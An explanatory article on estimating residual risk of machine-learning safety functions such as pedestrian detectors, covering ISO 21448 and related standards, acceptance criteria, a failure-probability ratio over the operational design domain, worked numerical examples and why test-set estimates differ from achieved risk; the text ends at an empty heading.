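# Residual risk of machine-learning functions: estimated risk, achieved risk and how the gap between them is covered

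## What residual risk means for a machine-learning function

A machine-learning (ML) function is a part of a technical system that engineers build by fitting a model to many examples instead of writing out rules. The usual example is pedestrian detection in a car that brakes by itself. In cars, trains, industrial robots and medical devices, an error by such a function can injure or kill someone, and development and testing do not remove every error. Someone therefore has to judge, before release and again while the system is in service, whether the risk that remains, called the residual risk, is low enough.

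### Hazard, risk and tolerable risk

Safety engineers take their basic terms from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), follows it in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

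If a car fails to detect a person stepping off the kerb, the result may be a bruise at walking pace or a death at 50 km/h, so the risk differs even though the error and its probability are the same. Engineers usually fix the hazard first, for example "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path at urban speeds", which settles the severity. They can then express the rest of the risk as a probability of unsafe behaviour per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the function must behave safely, such as one encounter with a pedestrian.

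Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, including those outside the learned model, such as a radar that cross-checks the camera. Tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a given context. That level depends on accident statistics, law and liability, and how much better than a human driver people expect a machine to be, so nobody can compute it from the model. The automotive standards express the same idea by defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

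### Why a learned function keeps some errors

Conventional safety engineering depends on a written specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Engineers identify hazards, estimate their likelihood and consequences, choose mitigations and write safety requirements for the system, its hardware and its software. They build to those requirements, verify and validate the result, monitor it in service and document every change. Verification checks the product against its specification, while validation checks that it serves its safety purpose in the real world. Most of the later steps refer back to the written requirements. Testers need them to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and reviewers trace code back to them.

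The other support is process rigour. Software does not wear out, and a conventional program with a bug fails whenever the same inputs and internal state recur, so engineers seldom assign a failure rate to code. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, they grade each safety goal from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The higher the grade, the stricter the development and test methods. This process produces evidence that the software was developed carefully, but it does not quantify the remaining risk. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, concede that the level of residual risk established by an argument based on such evidence is not always obvious, and that much depends on expert judgement and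 on chains of reasoning that the standards have made familiar.

Developers build a learned function from examples because they have no specification for it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for supervised learning, the method behind most perception functions. Developers start with a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), in which each label y is the output of an unknown function f for the input x. A training algorithm then searches for a function h that approximates f. For a camera, x is an image, and a single high-definition frame holds more than six million numbers. Nobody can write down the f that maps those numbers to "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Burton and Herd call the pedestrian an emergent phenomenon from the standpoint of the pixels, meaning that the concept exists at a different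 level from the values the computer receives.

As a specification, examples are always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then rests on an assumption of smoothness, as the National Academies explain: an input that lies between training examples should produce a response that lies between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way. The same report lists several ways in which errors get in:

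- The training data may have gaps, so that the model has seen little or nothing of some situations.
- Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones.
- The model may rely on a coincidence. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to depend on snow in the background.
- Human annotators make mistakes, such as leaving out the box around a pedestrian or drawing it in the wrong place.

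Distance, darkness, rain and fog also make the image itself ambiguous, whichever model is used. The report concludes that perception systems built with ML "will never be perfect" and that designers must plan for this.

That conclusion applies to perception in complex environments, not to every learned function. Burton and Herd cite an earlier project in which engineers built a convincing and comprehensive safety argument for a simple learned function. This was possible because they could determine the relevant properties of both the environment and the model with high certainty. Engineers can't determine either with that certainty for a pedestrian detector on city streets.

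### The operational design domain

A claim about residual risk holds only within stated limits. For automated vehicles, those limits are the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which designers intend the system to operate, such as road types, weather, light and speeds. The National Academies give the example of a driving system intended only for freeways, in daytime and in good weather. A detector that is adequate in those conditions may be useless on an unlit shopping street, but that does not weaken the claim about freeway driving.

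Narrowing the ODD is therefore one way to reduce risk. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) expects that for many applications, developers will reach a convincing argument only by restricting the operating scenarios or accepting that the function is sometimes unavailable.

The limits set by an operational design domain (ODD) are imperfect. A vehicle has to recognise when it has left its ODD, and if it uses a camera and a learned model to check for fog, that check has errors too. New things also appear inside the ODD, such as a kind of vehicle that did not exist when engineers collected the data. A list of permitted conditions also doesn't specify how often each one occurs, which matters because the usual bound on residual risk weights every input by its frequency.

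### Hazards without a broken part

For most of its history, functional safety dealt with things that break or are built wrongly. A camera-based detector can miss a person even when its hardware is sound and its code is correct. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, and ISO explicitly includes those of AI-based algorithms. ISO 26262 still covers faults in the electronics and software.

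In the standard's model of cause and effect, a functional insufficiency is a latent weakness that can remain in the system for years without consequence, and a triggering condition is a specific circumstance in a driving scenario that activates it. *Triggering condition* (2024), from FAME's European glossary of automated mobility, gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead. The sign exposes a weakness that the system has had since release, although nothing in the car is defective.

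In a pedestrian detector, the chain might start with training images that contain few people carrying large objects, so the model detects such people poorly (the insufficiency). A man then crosses the road with a mattress on his shoulder (the triggering condition). The model fails to detect him, which ISO calls an output insufficiency of one element. If no other element compensates, the car continues at speed, which is hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows only if the man is still in the way and neither he nor a driver reacts in time. Burton adds a step that matters for learned functions, in which software behind the model may compare successive frames or discard implausible outputs. A safety-related failure arises only when this post-processing does not sufficiently compensate for the model's error.

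Harm may occur only when more than one weakness coincides. In an example from the definitions in ISO (2022), a car has a highway assistant that requires an attentive driver and a camera that monitors the driver's attention. Harm requires one condition that makes the assistant steer wrongly, another that prevents the monitoring from detecting inattention, and a driver who is not looking. An estimate of residual risk has to cover such combinations, which counting the model's mistakes on a test set does not do.

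ISO divides functional insufficiencies into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. A detector's specification is insufficient if, for example, its requirements omit people in wheelchairs and the finished car drives towards one. If the requirements include them but the model still misses one in a hundred, the insufficiency is in performance. The draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), describes similar gaps in a specification, which leave a system unable to handle uncommon road signs.

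With a learned function, a gap in the specification is harder to distinguish from a weak model than the definitions suggest. The training data partly specify what the function should do, so a group of people missing from the data can be seen as either kind of problem. The remedies still differ. More training will not help if nobody has decided that the requirement includes the group, and a model can score perfectly on a test set that omits the same group.

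### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Burton lists what engineers have to add: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, how far away the pedestrian can be and how much of the person can be hidden when the function must still detect them, and how many misclassifications in a row the rest of the system can tolerate before the car does something unsafe. He writes the result as a safety contract, which requires the output to satisfy guarantees G whenever the input satisfies assumptions A (for example, that the camera is clean and the person is within 60 metres).

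Since nobody can prove that a perception function satisfies its contract for every possible input, developers need a threshold for how often it must do so. ISO defines an acceptance criterion as a criterion, qualitative or quantitative, that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. One of ISO's examples uses traffic statistics to derive a reasonable level of one accident per a given number of kilometres. Another compares an unwanted steering intervention with the force of a side wind, which drivers can demonstrably handle. Burton defines the acceptance criterion for an ML function more narrowly, as the smallest acceptable probability, AC, that the function meets its guarantees, so 1 − AC is the tolerable probability of failure.

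Developers check a validation target by computing a value from a sample of inputs and comparing it with the target. They use the outcome to argue that the acceptance criterion holds. For example, a hypothetical criterion might allow one dangerous miss in ten million encounters, which makes AC equal to 0.9999999. No test set of ordinary size can confirm that directly. The developers might instead set targets for the detection rate on labelled images, the longest run of consecutive misses, and the model's confidence scores, so that detections with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Burton treats such results as known facts from which engineers infer whether the criterion holds, and he expects that a single safety goal may need several such results. If the inference is faulty, a function can meet every validation target and still fail its acceptance criterion.

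### The assurance argument

The assurance argument is the document that sets out this inference. Burton and Herd, following a 2019 ISO standard, define it as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. A safety case is an assurance argument about safety, and Paterson and colleagues stress that it always concerns one system in one operating context. Regulators in nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices were asking for safety cases long before anyone proposed using learned functions in these fields.

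Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The diagram starts with a top-level goal, for instance that the detector's contribution to the risk of hitting a pedestrian is tolerable within the ODD. The engineers record the context (the ODD itself) and the assumptions beside this goal, such as that the test images resemble those the camera will capture in service. They then split the goal into smaller goals, perhaps one for the data, one for the trained model and one for its behaviour once installed in the car, until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, can support each one.

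An assurance argument for an ML function can be doubted in its context, its evidence or the step from evidence to claim, and Burton and Herd examine such arguments for weaknesses in each. If the test images do not resemble the street, the argument's top claim may be false even though every test report is accurate. The assurance gap is the unknown difference between the risk that engineers estimate and the actual risk of the deployed function.

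### What the standards and the law ask

ISO 21448 requires developers to set acceptance criteria for residual risk but leaves the tolerable level to them. They then evaluate that risk separately for known and unknown hazardous scenarios before anyone recommends release, and they continue to monitor for new problems in the field. The 2022 edition is still the current published version. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025 and began a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026.

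ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Its users have to argue, with evidence, that errors made by the AI elements leave no unreasonable risk.

Outside the car industry, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. According to the IET, it describes risk factors and methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it provides information rather than requirements, so it sets no limit on residual risk. In September 2023, the two bodies approved a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the report into preliminary requirements, with publication planned for 2026. The IET judged in 2024 that there was not yet an agreed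 body of knowledge on what makes an assurance process sufficient.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes judging residual risk a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, once the Act's rules for such systems apply to them. In the text adopted in 2024, providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and control those they cannot eliminate. They must also judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The article sets no figure for acceptable risk. It also does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector in an ordinary car, because the 2024 text leaves type-approved vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle legislation.

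## The residual-risk bound as a ratio over the operational design domain

Burton writes the safety contract as a logical statement:

for all inputs i: A(i) implies G(i, M(i))

Here i is one input, such as a camera image, and M(i) is the ML function's output for that input after any post-processing. A and G are the assumptions and guarantees. In an example by Burton and Herd, the assumptions cover the types of object in the environment and the quality of the sensor readings, and the guarantee is that the function locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres.

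No pedestrian detector for city streets satisfies this statement exactly, because missing one pedestrian, anywhere in the ODD and at any time in the car's life, makes it false.

### From the contract to a ratio

Burton therefore replaces "all inputs" with "a large enough share of inputs". Some inputs occur far more often than others, so the share needs weights. Let P(i) be the probability that an input met in operation is i. Over the whole ODD these probabilities add up to 1, and together they form the input distribution of the ODD. Now add up P(i) for every input that satisfies A, and call the sum Pr(A). Then add up P(i) for every input that satisfies A and whose output also satisfies G, and call that sum Pr(A and G). The function is acceptably safe if

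Pr(A and G) / Pr(A) ≥ AC

The left side is the conditional probability that the function keeps its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold. If each input is one demand, the achieved risk per demand is 1 minus this ratio and must not exceed 1 − AC. Setting AC to 1 restores the original contract, except that inputs with zero probability no longer matter.

The denominator keeps inputs outside A from counting as successes. Suppose that A holds for a tenth of all inputs and that the function fails on half of those. In logic, an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so "A implies G" is false for only 5 per cent of all inputs. Weighting the contract directly would therefore give a success rate of 95 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent by Pr(A) gives the correct failure rate of 50 per cent.

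Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that a model that has stopped learning is either always right or always wrong about a given image, so the randomness comes from which images come up. Pai defines the failure probability as the total probability of all inputs on which the model is wrong. This equals 1 minus Burton's ratio if every input satisfies the assumptions.

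Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects the use of random failure rates for software. Software failures have definite causes in the design, and Khlaaf argues that measuring them as random is infeasible and does not help uncover those causes. Pai's definition partly answers this objection by treating the inputs as random. It still depends on how often each input occurs, and Burton concedes that nobody can characterise that distribution perfectly for automated driving. So although the ratio defines the achieved risk, engineers can only estimate it, for example by counting failures in a test set.

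### Where the acceptance criterion comes from

The value of AC has to come from outside the ratio. ISO 21448 names principles for justifying a quantitative criterion but, as *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) points out, gives no guidance on setting one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists these principles and the data each one requires.

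| Principle | The risk is acceptable if | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | reducing it further would take effort out of proportion to the benefit | studies of which further safety measures are feasible |
| *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good" | the new system is no more dangerous overall than the one it replaces | the record or acceptance criteria of comparable systems |
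| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | the system does not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest | mortality statistics for the market |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | the system prevents more harm than it causes | estimates of the harm prevented |

The choice of principle can decide whether a product is acceptable. Under a positive risk balance, a system that kills 50 people whom a human driver would have spared is acceptable if it saves 60 others. The same system might still fail under ALARP if an affordable second sensor would prevent half of those 50 deaths. GAMAB requires a predecessor for comparison, and Burton and McDermid recommend it only where data on one exist.

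Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from an annex to ISO 21448, in which an emergency braking system sometimes brakes unnecessarily. The annex requires that this happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers calculate the limit by dividing the distance that all vehicles cover in a year by the number of such collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the limit is one unnecessary braking per 2 million kilometres. This limit is too strict in one respect, because many unnecessary brakings cause no collision. It is also too lenient, because emergency braking cannot prevent all the collisions in the statistics.

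Burton and McDermid also expect developers to adjust their targets as more people use a system. At one serious injury per 10 million hours, a thousand cars that each drive 400 hours a year would cause an average of one serious injury every 25 years. A million such cars would cause 40 a year at the same risk per hour.

### From harm per hour to failures per encounter

Acceptance principles usually give a rate of harm, such as injuries per hour or per kilometre, whereas AC is a probability per demand. Betschinske and colleagues describe two calculations, both based on ISO 21448, that convert the rate into the probability. Because not every failure hurts someone, developers first divide the tolerable rate of harm by the probability that a failure leads to harm. That probability is the product of the chances that the circumstances are dangerous, that nobody averts the accident, and that the result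 is severe enough to count. Developers then divide the resulting tolerable rate of failures by the number of demands per hour to get the tolerable failure probability per demand.

Take an invented limit of one serious injury to a pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose that in one out of five misses, the pedestrian is still in the car's path when the car arrives. In one out of five of those cases, neither the driver nor the pedestrian averts the collision, and half of the collisions cause a serious injury. One miss in 50 then leads to such an injury (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02), so the tolerable rate of misses is 10⁻⁷ / 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If a pedestrian enters the car's path once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour, the tolerable probability of a miss per encounter is 5 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.02 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and AC is 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.99975.

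The result is sensitive to every assumption. If pedestrians step out twice as often, the tolerable miss probability halves. The choice of event that the limit covers matters even more. Burton and McDermid mention an EU target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. If the invented limit applied to misses instead of injuries, the detector could miss only 5 pedestrians in a million. Betschinske and colleagues also report a warning from earlier work that the conditional probabilities may depend on the system itself, because the way a car drives influences which situations it gets into. Figures from human driving may therefore not apply to the system.

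Unwanted braking can happen at any moment on an empty road, so it has no natural demand, and a limit per hour or per kilometre suits it better. A detector needs a separate criterion for each hazard. Burton notes that these criteria can conflict, because tuning a model to miss fewer pedestrians often makes it report more pedestrians who are not there.

### A worked example

The following figures for a pedestrian detector are also invented. Every encounter satisfies the assumptions, so Pr(A) is 1.

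| Condition | Share of encounters | Failure probability per encounter | Contribution to achieved risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 0.0001 | 0.00008 |
| Dry night | 18% | 0.0005 | 0.00009 |
| Rainy night | 2% | 0.01 | 0.00020 |
| All conditions | 100% | | 0.00037 |

Each contribution is the share multiplied by the failure probability. The achieved risk is 3.7 in 10,000, against a tolerable 2.5 in 10,000. The corresponding ratio, the probability that the function keeps its guarantees, is 0.99963. The criterion requires 0.99975, so the function fails it. Under the earlier assumptions about collisions, the function would cause about 1.5 serious injuries per 10 million hours instead of one.

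Rainy nights make up 2 per cent of the encounters and 54 per cent of the failures. Perfect detection by day would still leave a risk of 2.9 in 10,000. Cutting the failure probability on rainy nights from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent would alone be just enough to meet the criterion. The unmodified function would also pass in a drier city where rainy nights made up 0.5 per cent of encounters and dry nights 19.5 per cent, with a risk of 2.3 in 10,000.

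### Frames, sequences and encounters

In the example, one input is one encounter. But perception models usually process single frames, and developers often report errors per frame, which changes how much each encounter counts. At 30 frames a second, an adult who waits at the kerb for ten seconds appears in 300 frames. A child who runs out from behind a van may appear in 15, so a ratio over frames would count the adult 20 times as much as the child.

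Pai shows how much the two measures can differ. His example is a camera system that warns an aircraft's crew when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The detector processes 12 images on the approach, and downstream software confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. An earlier safety assessment allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. Since an average flight involves two such signs, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The binomial formula then gives a maximum permissible miss probability of about 0.124 per image, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. By the same formula, a model that misses the sign in one image out of ten leads to only about 5 unconfirmed signs in 100,000.

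This calculation is valid only if a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. Pai assumes this independence and argues for it, but fog or glare can spoil all 12 images at once. In the extreme case, where all the images succeed or fail together, the function would fail on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective.

A guarantee that limits consecutive misses makes sense only if i is a sequence, because a single frame cannot satisfy or violate it. For residual risk, the encounter is the better unit, since people come to harm in encounters, and per-frame results are evidence about the encounter. Whatever the unit, it has to be stated. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint that proposes a method for evaluating deployed AI systems, requires every rate to come with its exposure unit and denominator. Pai's halved figure shows why this is needed, since the paper gives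 it "per flight" and later per taxi operation, although dividing by the number of signs makes it a probability per sign.

### Inputs outside the assumptions

If the contract assumes a clean camera, an encounter with mud on the lens is left out of both the numerator and the denominator, even though the car is inside its ODD and the pedestrian is in at least as much danger. Suppose a detector meets its criterion exactly, with 2.5 failures in 10,000 encounters that satisfy the assumptions. If 1 per cent of all encounters violate the assumptions, and the detector misses one pedestrian in 20 in those, it fails in about 7.5 of every 10,000 encounters overall. This is three times the tolerable figure, but the ratio still equals AC.

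For this reason Burton requires a further argument that the assumptions are valid and remain true in operation. Burton and Herd add that assumptions can become false as the environment changes or as engineers adapt the system to other tasks. They suggest testing the function with inputs that violate A, which provides evidence about its robustness and about whether the assumptions were appropriate.

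Differing from the training data does not by itself remove an input from the ratio. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, distinguishes images that comply with the ODD from those that resemble the training data. An image can belong to the ODD without resembling the training data. If such an image satisfies A, it keeps its full weight in the ratio, and an error on it counts as a failure.

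A developer can also raise the ratio by narrowing the ODD. If rainy nights are excluded from the ODD in the worked example, the remaining risk is 0.00017 / 0.98, or about 1.7 in 10,000, and the function passes. The model has not changed, so whether pedestrians are any safer depends on what the car does when it rains after dark. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI systems, limits its bound on the failure probability to a specified domain and requires a runtime check that flags inputs from outside it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, treats all later guarantees as void once a system leaves its ODD, even if it can physically continue.

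Narrowing the ODD far enough makes the claim worthless. A detector whose ODD contains only adults standing still at noon on an empty test track could reach a ratio close to 1. The ratio alone does not show the exclusion, because it is calculated only over the inputs that remain. Developers can show it by reporting the ratio together with the share of expected encounters that the claim still covers. In the worked example, that share drops from 100 to 98 per cent.

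### Averages and unequal harm

Suppose engineers in the worked example eliminate every failure by day and halve the failures on dry nights, but don't reduce failures on rainy nights. The achieved risk falls to 2.45 in 10,000, so the function passes. On rainy nights it still misses one pedestrian in 100, which is 40 times the tolerable average. Much of the remaining harm falls on people who often walk in the rain after dark, such as night-shift workers.

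Betschinske and colleagues distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk a technology imposes on society, from microscopic risk, which a system poses in a single scenario, and argue that developers must consider both. The ratio measures macroscopic risk. Burton and McDermid expect that a varied ODD will need acceptance criteria for specific scenarios, standardised across the industry. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing automated driving systems, expresses such a criterion as an upper limit on the probability of hazardous behaviour, given a particular kind of situation. *CUBICS* (2026) divides the ODD into situations and gives each component a separate safety contract for each situation. It then derives a guarantee for each situation and an overall guarantee.

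Dividing the ODD has limited benefit. Encounters on rainy nights can be divided further into those with children, wheelchair users or people in dark coats, but each smaller group contains fewer encounters from which to estimate a failure probability. Someone also has to choose the groups, preferably before the test results are in. Applying the limit for the average to every situation is also stricter than the acceptance principle requires. A workable compromise is to keep the limit on the average and add a looser limit for any single situation.

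The ratio also counts every failure once, whatever its consequences. A detector that misses people in car parks and one that misses them on fast roads can have the same ratio, although the second will kill more people. ISO 21448 does not correct for this automatically. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard selects relevant hazards based only on whether severity and controllability are zero or nonzero, so a hazard that can bruise and one that can kill both remain on the list. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of setting a separate crash-rate limit for each severity class, which produces several ratios with different values of AC.

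Another remedy is to weight each failure by the harm it causes. Srivastava calculates the expected loss per exposure as the probability of failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm. This separates the two detectors, but the expected loss is still an average, so a one-in-10,000 chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of 100 deaths both give 0.0001 expected deaths. Srivastava therefore also requires at least one severe but plausible scenario for each high-consequence harm, even when the expected loss is low. The method does not put numbers on harms that have no natural scale, such as damage to trust.

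### Harm without an error

Suppose the detector recognises a pedestrian at 60 metres, as its contract requires. The car brakes hard, and the van behind runs into it. The function has met every guarantee, so this encounter counts as a success in the ratio.

Srivastava treats such cases as a separate pathway to harm. The expected loss from this pathway is the probability that behaviour meeting every claim causes harm, times the average severity. It has no term for failure, so evidence that a function rarely fails has no bearing on it. Developers need evidence about the consequences of correct behaviour, which in this case means data on following traffic. Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated R-BED empirically, and the worked example is a synthetic agent that handles refunds. The distinction between failure and harm does not depend on that validation, and it is not new. Khlaaf, drawing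 on established safety engineering, argues that safety requirements should address the harm a system can cause while it meets its specification. In her example, an automated car has to change into the correct lane before a turn. Under the safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

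Engineers can address some harms by extending incomplete guarantees, but a guarantee for the detector cannot limit how hard the car brakes, because another component controls braking. So 1 minus the ratio is the risk from broken guarantees, and it equals the function's whole contribution to residual risk only if keeping the guarantees is enough to prevent harm.

### Systems without a bounded domain

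The ratio requires a set of possible inputs and the frequency of each. A car maker can at least describe the roads, weather and speeds it designed a function for. Developers of a general-purpose language model have no comparable description, because the same model may draft contracts, explain homework and answer medical questions.

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that this lack of a defined operating envelope had made the risk of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate, and proposed extending the ODD to AI systems in general. Her scheme describes an application in five categories:

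- the application domain, such as law or human health
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data the model processes
- the vectors, meaning the data, models, software and interfaces through which hazards can arise
- protected characteristics such as age, disability and language
- the assets at stake, such as data and money

Developers then assess the risk of each intended use separately. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and no standard assessment exists for "generic" vehicles.

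The proposal replaces one undefined ratio with many that someone could at least try to define. For a hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge letters, a demand could be one letter and a guarantee could be that the summary omits no allergy. The assumptions might require a typed letter in a supported language. The proposal does not provide the input distribution. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods outside the paper's scope and regards the probability of failure in AI systems as an open problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* identifies a related gap for agents, where the check that keeps the agent inside the ODD may become unreliable if inputs drift away from the distribution under which engineers certified the ODD.

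Deliberate misuse is harder still to express as a ratio, because people who want to misuse a language model respond to its safeguards, unlike rain, which does not respond to a pedestrian detector. Srivastava notes that the probability of an attempt changes with the system and its controls, so there is no fixed P(i) to sum over. A success rate from adversarial tests applies only to the version that the testers attacked and the effort they put in.

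## Why estimated risk and achieved risk differ

Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly for a pedestrian detector, so test engineers run the detector on a sample of inputs and count the failures.

### The measured failure rate

Burton calls the result of this count the measured failure rate:

λ = (samples that satisfy A but whose output violates G) / (samples that satisfy A)

If a detector misses 19 pedestrians in 100,000 test encounters, all of which satisfy the assumptions, λ is 0.00019. Developers then compare 1 − λ with the acceptance criterion AC.

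Unlike the ratio, this formula has no weights P(i), so each sample counts equally. Burton notes that λ stands for the failure probability per demand, assuming all inputs are equally likely. Since they are not, he asks developers to choose test inputs that reflect the distribution expected in the ODD.

A little algebra shows why that choice matters. Let Q(i) be the probability that a test sample is input i, and let f(i) be 1 if the function fails on i and 0 if it does not. Suppose that every input satisfies A. Over many test sets of the same kind, λ averages to the sum of Q(i) × f(i), while the achieved risk is the sum of P(i) × f(i). The average λ therefore differs from the achieved risk by

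the sum over all inputs of (Q(i) − P(i)) × f(i)

This is zero if Q equals P, which is what it means for the samples to represent the ODD. Otherwise it is zero only by coincidence, for instance if the test contains too many sunny days and too few rainy nights but the function fails equally often in both.

Burton's formula counts unique samples, but removing duplicates can distort the proportions of different situations in the data. If developers delete recordings that look nearly the same, a situation that cars encounter ten thousand times a year and one that they encounter once may each end up with one sample.

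Machine-learning theory calls the two quantities empirical risk and statistical risk. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, defines a model's empirical risk as its average error over a dataset and its statistical risk as its average error over the true distribution of inputs and labels. If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, the empirical risk is λ and the statistical risk is the failure probability. According to the paper, only the empirical risk can be measured, because measuring the statistical risk requires exact knowledge of the distribution.

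A theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis connects estimated and achieved risk by limiting how far a model's error in operation can exceed its error on the training data. This margin shrinks as the number of samples grows and widens with the complexity of the model. Delseny and colleagues calculate that a deep network with a complexity value of 100,000 would need around 10¹⁵ samples for a margin of 1 in 100,000. They call the approach theoretically correct but practically intractable, though they expect tighter theorems. A separate test set needs far fewer samples, because the model was not trained on them. Both methods assume that the samples come from the same distribution as the data in operation.

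### The assurance gap and the model's own confidence

The assurance gap that Burton and Herd describe in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* can be written as achieved risk minus estimated risk. If the gap is positive, the function is more dangerous than its developers believe. The gap is unknown by definition, because engineers who knew it would correct the estimate.

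The assurance gap concerns what engineers know about the failure rate over the whole ODD. It differs from the uncertainty that a model reports about its output for a single input, such as a detector's score of 0.8 for one pedestrian in one image. A model may score every image at 0.99 even if nobody has tested it at night. Engineers may also know the failure rate of a model with low scores quite precisely.

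Developers also need evidence that the scores are correct. As Burton and Herd explain, learning theory requires conditions such as independent samples and an unchanged distribution between training and use. These conditions often do not hold, so a score of 0.8 may not mean that the model is right 80 per cent of the time. Delseny and colleagues add that software can easily convert any set of outputs into numbers that obey the rules of probability, and that manipulated images can receive high scores. Developers can adjust the scores on a separate calibration dataset, but the adjusted scores may not remain correct on a rainy night, depending on what that dataset contains.

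### Four premises

Burton and Herd's reasoning applies to any function whose inputs are too varied to list. It has four premises:

1. Nobody knows the input distribution of the ODD exactly.
2. Nobody can test every input.
3. Failures are more common in some parts of the ODD than in others.
4. Testers often cannot observe the guarantee itself and measure a substitute.

If they hold, an estimate can differ from the achieved risk even when the testers have made no mistake, and the testers cannot tell by how much from the test results alone.

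*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes many highly automated systems as operating in an open context, an environment that nobody can specify completely. Such an environment changes over time and contains rare conditions that designers did not, and perhaps could not, know about. Its input distribution can't be fully known, because nobody can list every possible input, let alone how often each occurs.

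Exhaustive testing is impossible because there are too many possible inputs. If a street scene is described by twenty properties, such as the light, the road surface and the pedestrian's clothing, and each property has five possible values, there are already about 95 trillion combinations, and countless different images fit each one.

A learned function fails where a triggering condition meets a weakness, so its failures are spread unevenly across inputs. A test set can contain almost none of the inputs that cause failures even when it is large, or too many of them when it is small. Burton accepts that a sufficiently large sample would give a suitable estimate if every input were equally likely to cause a failure.

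Testers use substitute measurements because guarantees refer to the real world, and test data may not record the real-world quantity. For example, a detector may be guaranteed to locate objects to within 20 centimetres. If nobody surveyed a pedestrian's position when the camera recorded the scene, testers can only compare the model's box with one drawn by an annotator. In other cases they measure properties such as robustness to sensor noise, on the hypothesis that a robust model will also meet its guarantees. Burton calls the step from such results to the acceptance criterion a "leap of faith" and wants developers to choose evidence that keeps it as small as possible.

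Estimated and achieved risk can differ even if only some of these premises hold. Incomplete testing alone leaves an error due to chance. Not knowing the input distribution matters only because failures cluster. If a function failed equally often under all conditions, its failure rate would be the same under any mix of them. Substitutes can distort the estimate even if testing covers every input and weights each one correctly.

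### Unknown does not mean unfavourable

The premises don't determine the size or direction of the difference. In the worked example, where the achieved risk is 3.7 in 10,000, a cautious test team might divide the test set equally among day, dry night and rainy night. The expected estimate would then be about 35 in 10,000, more than nine times the achieved risk. Adding difficult cases, which Burton recommends for finding failures, has the same effect on λ unless the testers reweight the results.

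Delseny and colleagues conclude more than the premises support when they expect performance in operation to be "very different" from performance on the dataset, and worse, because real life is more diverse. They are comparing operation with error on the training data, where a model has the advantage of having already seen the answers. A separate test set removes that advantage. Whether risk estimates from well-designed test sets are usually too low is an empirical question.

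### A function simple enough to inspect

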